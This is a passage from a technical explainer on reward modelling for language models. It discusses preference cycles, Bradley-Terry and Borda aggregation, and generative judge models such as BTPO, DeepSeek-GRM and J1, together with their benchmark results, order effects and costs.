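In every row, GPM has the higher raw win rate but the lower corrected one. Its chatbots wrote longer answers, 65% longer in the last row. The simpler explanation is that they won because the judge favours long answers, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be rewarding thoroughness. Either way, these results are poor evidence that GPM trains better chatbots.

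### How common are cycles?

A single judge can produce a cycle by overlooking small differences. Suppose A is slightly more accurate than B, and B slightly more accurate than C, but C has the best style and A the worst. A judge who can't see the small differences in accuracy picks B over A and C over B on style. The difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, so the judge picks A over C. Munos and colleagues cite work on whether people really behave like this, going back to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969.

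A crowd can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example equivalent to this one:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If three judges rank three answers at random, a majority cycle like this appears 5.6% of the time, and with a very large number of judges it appears 8.8% of the time. Judges who share some standards should produce fewer cycles.

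The usual training data can't show how common cycles are. Most datasets have two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers, but a ranking can't contain a cycle.

Even with three answers per prompt, collecting only one judgment per pair is misleading. Judges who choose at random between three equally good answers produce a cycle 25% of the time. If Bradley-Terry holds, and the first answer beats the second and the second beats the third 70% of the time, the judgments still form a cycle 15% of the time. A real cycle of 70% preferences would raise this only to 37%. The direction of the cycles is better evidence than their frequency, because under Bradley-Terry chance cycles are equally common in both directions. A researcher would need around 50 judgments of each pair to reliably tell a 70% preference from an even split.

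The tests by Munos and colleagues contain a cycle among whole policies. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model beat the self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat a policy averaged over its training 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat the reward-model policy 51.0% of the time. These margins are so small that the cycle may well be due to chance.

### One score for a divided crowd

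Disagreement between judges affects a single score even when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five judges rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and all five judges prefer B to C.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
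| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first because B has the highest average win rate. It predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

Ranking options by their average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons implicitly applies this rule. Their result covers any "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as who the judge is or which criterion they had in mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every loss function for preferences is also a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designer meant to choose one.

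The Borda count's choice of B may be reasonable here, since every judge ranks B first or second, while two in five rank A last. The Nash solution always answers A, because A beats each rival head to head.

This complicates Munos and colleagues' argument that the Nash approach better reflects a diverse population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle. Reward maximisation then picks one answer, while the Nash policy gives each about a third of the time. But without a cycle, the Nash policy can ignore a 40% minority completely. A penalty for leaving the reference policy also weakens the contrast between the two methods. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the rewards of the best and second-best answers differ by only about 0.013. With λ = 0.1, training would raise the odds of the best over the second by 14%.

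A more serious problem is that pooled comparisons give too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the Borda count as an answer's percentile among the alternatives, averaged over contexts. If the values in each context follow a bell curve, tripling an answer's advantage over the mean from one standard deviation to three raises it only from the 84th percentile to the 99.9th.

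Their example is a chatbot that advises students, a minority of whom have low incomes and badly need to hear about Pell Grants, the US government grants for such students. Suppose that mentioning the grants is worth −0.5 standard deviations to 80% of students and +3 to the other 20%, while an ordinary answer is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning the grants has the higher average value, 0.2. But its average percentile is 45, against 50 for the ordinary answer, so a reward model fitted to comparisons would score the ordinary answer higher.

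The proposed remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number, like the distributions over grades described earlier. For the grant answer, this distribution would ideally have one peak at −0.5 and another at 3. A developer could then see that an answer divides people and decide how to treat it. But when each pair has only one judgment, the model has to infer disagreement from patterns across many pairs.

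Score distributions can also express some cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example with three sets of numbers: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. A random number from the first set beats one from the second five times in nine. The second set beats the third equally often, and so does the third against the first. However, no three independent distributions can produce a cycle in which every preference exceeds about 62%, so the 70% cycle still needs vectors or a joint network.

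### When a preference is almost certain

A single score lets a model predict comparisons that nobody has made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that these predictions can be fragile. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If B beats C only 2% of the time, the odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B divided by 49.

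| A beats B | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

A change of less than two percentage points in one preference changes another by almost 50 because the link is nearly flat at its ends. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth, symmetrical link that rises from 0 to 1 has the same weakness. Real data would rarely be enough to estimate such probabilities that precisely, since A would have to win about 150 comparisons in a row before a researcher could rule out a probability of 98%.

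They tested whether this happens in a language model by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on synthetic preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no example compared the first with the third. They varied how often the second beat the third. Comparatively small changes in the data swung the model's preference between the first and third from near 0 to near 1. But some large swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, so the formula only partly explains the results.

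A developer can reduce the sensitivity by making extreme preferences less extreme. At 99% and 1%, a change of one percentage point in the first preference moves the prediction by about 25 points. If label smoothing kept all predictions between 5% and 95%, the same change would move it by at most about 5 points. But the model could then no longer represent a preference that really is almost unanimous, such as one against a dangerous answer.

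A vector model or a joint network doesn't have to derive one preference from two others, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. But if nobody has compared A with C, the model's prediction for that pair depends entirely on how the network generalises.

### The case for a single score

When each answer has a single score, best-of-N sampling can always pick a winner. A vector model needs an extra rule to choose among answers in a cycle, such as picking the one with the highest average score against the other candidates. That rule ranks the answers, which discards the cycle the vectors represented.

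A model that gives each answer a single score can also learn from fewer labels. Eight comparisons that connect nine answers in a chain allow at least a rough estimate of all 36 preferences, whereas a fully general table needs judgments of every pair. GPM falls in between, because it still computes every preference from vectors that have only a few dimensions per answer.

Theory suggests the difference may be smaller than this counting implies. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to 1/ε for both general preferences and Bradley-Terry. The two can still need different numbers of labels. For learning from fresh comparisons, the bound for general preferences also grows with the complexity of the set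 of possible preference functions, and functions of two answers are usually a richer set than functions of one. The bound also includes a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 when λ = 0.1.

The remaining argument for a single score is that many apparent cycles may be noise. A model flexible enough to express a real cycle can also fit an accidental one, while a single score averages it out. This argument holds for careless judges, but not for the five judges who split over A and B, because each of them is perfectly consistent. Collecting more of their judgments would only reduce the uncertainty around the single-score model's wrong prediction that 58% prefer B.

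## Generative reward models: judgments written as text

The General Preference Model replaced the single score with a vector, but still used an added layer to produce it. A generative reward model keeps the language model's own vocabulary layer, so its output is text. It usually writes an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict, which lets it check a calculation or a claim before it decides. A developer can also use more computation to get a better judgment, by generating several assessments and combining them.

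### From text to a reward

The verdict can take several forms, which differ in how developers train the judge model and in what a policy can learn from it.

| Verdict | Usual training signal for the judge model | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if one answer is good | Bradley-Terry likelihood | The probability or its logarithm |
| A written number for each answer | 1 if the preferred answer gets the higher number | The number, or a sum over several assessments |
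| A written choice between two answers | 1 if the choice matches the label | Wins in a tournament, or the choices themselves as data for DPO |

Only the "Yes" probability needs a link function during the judge model's training. For written numbers and choices, the training program checks whether the verdict agrees with the annotator. If the developer later trains a policy on the choices with DPO, that training uses the logistic link.

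Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, use the probability of "Yes" as the strength in the original Bradley-Terry formula. An answer with a 95% chance of "Yes" is then predicted to beat one with a 5% chance in 95% of comparisons. The score is the logarithm of this probability. It can't rise above zero but has no lower limit, so the model can predict near-certain preferences. However, "Yes" no longer means that an answer is good. To predict that 95% of annotators prefer an excellent answer to a good one, the model must give the good one at most a 5.3% chance of "Yes".

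A judge model that chooses between two answers also assigns a probability to the token for each choice. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* describes a judge whose first token is "A" or "B", and whose training loss applies the logistic function to the difference between those two probabilities. That difference can't exceed 1, so the loss never falls below 0.31, just as with a sigmoid output. This limit does no harm if the developer only wants to know which answer won.

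Generative reward models also sometimes fail to produce a usable verdict. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that one 32-billion-parameter judge model produced invalid outputs 46.7% of the time when it had to score each long answer, and 23.3% of the time when it had to select the best one.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Preference data record which answer won, but not what a sound assessment of it would have been. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the assessment as a hidden variable. The model could write many different assessments o of answer A, each leading to its own probability of "Yes", and the strength of A is the average over all of them:

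p(A) = average of P(Yes | A, o) over the assessments the model might write

P(A preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Averaging the "Yes" probabilities before predicting the winner can give a different result from averaging the predictions. Suppose A's "Yes" probability is 0.9 after half of its assessments and 0.1 after the rest, while B's is always 0.3. Averaging the probabilities first gives A a strength of 0.5 and a 62.5% chance of winning. Making a separate prediction from each of A's probabilities gives 75% and 25%, which average to 50%.

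When the annotator prefers A, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − P) × (∇log p(A) − ∇log p(B))

where P is the predicted probability that A wins. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient with log p as the score. Nobody can average over every possible assessment, so Feng and colleagues sample four per answer and estimate

∇log p(A) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × [∇log P(Yes | A, oᵢ) + ∇log P(oᵢ | A)]

where ωᵢ is the "Yes" probability after assessment i, divided by the total for all four. The first term makes "Yes" more likely after that assessment, and the second makes the assessment itself more likely. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. For the rejected answer the signs reverse, so training suppresses the assessments that most favoured it.

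The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of samples grows, but it is slightly biased with only four samples. The researchers also pass the weights to GRPO as rewards for the assessments. GRPO rescales them, so the update to the reasoning only approximates the formula.

### How this differs from rewarding correct verdicts

Most generative judge models learn from a simpler signal, a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, so the expected reward is P, the probability of a correct verdict. Maximising P is the same as minimising 1 − P, which is the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues proposed for noisy labels. Like that loss, this reward tolerates random label errors but does not capture how strong a preference is.

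The table shows how the verdict reward and the likelihood also differ, across cases, in how strongly they push up the log-odds of a correct verdict. The third column includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, assuming a large group of samples.

| Chance of a correct verdict | Reward for correct verdicts | The same reward under GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
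| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

GRPO gives the same weight to a pair that the model nearly always gets right as to one it nearly always gets wrong. The likelihood gives much more weight to the second kind, through the factor 1 − P. Feng and colleagues consider this factor to be what earlier methods lacked.

### What the likelihood objective achieved

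The researchers trained four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with each method, on the same 14,000 to 20,000 comparisons per task. These are average accuracies over the four models, calculated from their results:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 67.9% | 59.5% | 79.6% |
| Choice without reasoning | 68.0% | 51.0% | 75.2% |
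| Reasoning, then a choice (GRPO) | 63.6% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning, then a number (GRPO) | 57.2% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4% | 61.4% | 84.7% |

Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) beat the scalar model in all twelve combinations of language model and task, mostly by small margins. Each test set has only 784 to 1,000 pairs, and the paper gives two different maths scores for one of its own models, 85.4% and 87.6%. The most convincing gain is on maths, where reasoning ought to help most.

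In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the factor 1 − P lowered maths accuracy from 81.6% to 62.1%, which supports the factor's role. Giving a scalar model assessments written by the untrained language model raised its maths accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, so adding text to the input is not enough. But none of the experiments tested the "Yes" probability without any reasoning, so part of BTPO's advantage might come from the form of the output.

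I would be more careful with the near-chance scores of the GRPO judges.

The researchers gave these models no supervised warm-up, and without it, formatting errors can reduce a judge's accuracy to chance. But they also tested RM-R1, a public 7-billion-parameter judge model that had received this warm-up, and it scored only 55.0% on their maths pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of RM-R1 built on the same language model at 86.7% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Something in the test setup, such as the prompt, may therefore explain part of the failure.

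### DeepSeek-GRM and J1

Rewarding correct verdicts has worked better elsewhere. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model based on Google's Gemma-2-27B. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to the question, then a critique, then a whole number from 1 to 10 for every answer. Training rewards it when the best answer gets the highest number. Removing the principles lowered its average score on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

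On a scale of ten whole numbers, two good answers can easily both get an 8. Liu and colleagues therefore generate up to 32 assessments and add up each answer's scores. With 32 assessments, the total can take 289 values. They shuffle the answers before each assessment because the model reads them together and their order could affect the scores. A second reward model, with an ordinary scalar output, can then discard the half of the assessments that look least reliable.

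Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges, using 22,000 artificial comparisons and no human preference labels. For chat, a language model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the prompt. For maths, the worse answer had the wrong result. The main version of J1 writes its reasoning and then chooses between two answers.

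On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark of human preferences and questions with checkable answers, the larger J1 scored 69.6. DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2, or 65.2 with 32 filtered assessments. This comparison is weak evidence about the training methods because the larger J1 had more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-GRM. The smaller J1 scored 59.8.

### Order effects and ties

A judge model that reads two answers together can favour one because of its position. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on both orders and also tried rewarding it only when it was right in both. They trained another version to score one answer at a time, which rules out order effects but allows ties.

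The results below are for PPE's questions with checkable answers.

| Judge model | Right in both orders, or higher score for the right answer | Verdict flips or ties |
|---|---|---|
| J1 8B, choice | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1 8B, choice, reward for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1 8B, one answer at a time | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| J1 70B, choice | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| J1 70B, one answer at a time | 65.0% | 13.7% |

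Most of the large apparent advantage of scoring one answer at a time comes from the measure. If a coin toss settled every tie, the 8-billion-parameter scorer would be right 58.5% of the time, compared with about 59% for the version that chooses between answers shown in a single order. For the larger model, the figures are 71.9% and about 73%.

A developer could use flips to decide which pairs to discard, though this requires running every comparison twice. When the smaller model gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for the scorer on pairs without a tie. Pairwise choices can also form cycles, which is impossible when each response is scored separately.

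### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound assessment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with critiques people had written for the HelpSteer3 dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, and a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model did so with 44%. On maths problems, by contrast, correct answers with invalid reasoning were rare.

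A critique counts as "flawed" here if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so a valid critique may be called flawed because it names different faults. The researchers checked the measure against only 49 hand-labelled examples. The version they used in training, in which GPT-5 mini extracted and matched the main points, agreed with 86% of those labels. When GPT-5 mini was instead asked directly whether a critique was correct, its answers agreed with only 49%.

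The training method gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the critique also matches the human one. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. Most datasets have no human critiques, so a separate scalar model learns to predict the reward and supplies the bonus for examples without them. This model has to keep learning while the judge model trains, because its accuracy falls as the judge's writing changes.

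For a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. The effect on policies was larger. When four judge models compared a policy trained with this reward model against one trained with a verdict-only version, the first won 52% of the time, lost 39%, and tied the rest. In best-of-8 sampling on programming problems, this reward model raised the success rate from 77% to 86%, while the verdict-only version lowered it to 75%.

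Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a judge model only for its verdicts can make its reasoning worse. On HelpSteer3, this training raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Their remedy, STEP-GRM, rewards the judge for agreeing on each criterion with a second model, which is given one criterion at a time and never the final verdict. Together with guidance on which criteria to choose, this raised accuracy to 76.7% on verdicts and 65.8% on criteria. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar decline under verdict-only training and finds that a combined reward raised agreement with human reasoning from 25% to 37%.

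### Against scalar models

Models on public leaderboards differ in size and amount of training data as well as in output form, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The BTPO experiments avoid this problem, as does comparing DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar Bradley-Terry model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same Gemma model on all the data the scalar model could use.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
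|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered assessments | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one assessment, DeepSeek-GRM's average is only 1.3 points higher than the scalar model's. The scalar model scores higher on two of the four tests, and still does when DeepSeek-GRM writes 32 assessments. Its advantage on checkable answers is surprising, since reasoning should help there. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model detects hidden features of correct reasoning, while DeepSeek-GRM isn't yet good enough at checking the steps.

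More recent scores show how close the two approaches are. The table draws on results published in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| F/S-RM, 8B | Choice without reasoning | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| F/S-RM, 8B | Choice after reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| J1, 70B | Choice after reasoning | 93.3 | 82.7 | 70.8 |
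| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Written numbers | 88.5 | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | Choice after reasoning | 87.2 | 75.7 | – |

J1's JudgeBench score is the average over both orders. Other tables often give it as 60.0, which counts only pairs that J1 judged correctly in both orders. STEP-GRM has the highest average in its own paper's table from November 2026, but that table omits Skywork-Reward-V2 and F/S-RM, which both score higher on the same two benchmarks.

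F/S-RM is the judge model from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, and its two rows show the same trained network with and without reasoning. Reasoning adds 4 to 8 points on each benchmark, though the second of the two training stages trained only the verdicts given after reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2 starts from the same Qwen3 language model and nearly matches F/S-RM with reasoning, without generating any text. But it was trained on 20 million comparisons, compared with 20,000 for F/S-RM. Reasoning may therefore partly substitute for data, which would make it most useful where human labels are scarce.

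### The cost of reasoning

A scalar model reads an answer once and returns a number, whereas J1 generates about 500 tokens to compare two answers, or 300 to 400 to score one. Ranking eight answers by comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgments and about 28,000 tokens, while scoring each answer separately takes about 2,800. *IRPM* (2026) proposes a judge model that scores one answer at a time for this reason.

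Generating 500 tokens costs 0.1 cents with GPT-5 mini and 0.75 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the prices Wang and colleagues list, excluding any charge for reading the answers. At 500 tokens per comparison, ranking eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts by comparing every pair in both orders would cost about $5,600 with GPT-5 mini or $42,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Generating the assessments in parallel reduces the time needed but not the computation.

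Reasoning only when needed reduces token use modestly. F/S-RM gives its immediate verdict when it is confident and reasons otherwise. This cut its token use by 22.5% on average without lowering accuracy, but by only 6% on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard.

The extra computation may not produce a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judge models to compare short stories, then used the models' choices between fresh answers to train policies with DPO. Judge models that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight settings, judge models that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Even within one training run, a reasoning judge model with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy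 than a later version with 82.3%.

The ratings came from a larger model that also answered immediately and had supplied the training labels, so it may have shared the preferences of the judge models that answered the same way. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the policies trained without reasoning in only 42. The two kinds of judge model also learned by different methods, supervised training for immediate answers and GRPO for reasoning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the lower ratings. The higher ratings didn't mean more varied writing either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without reasoning began with the same line.
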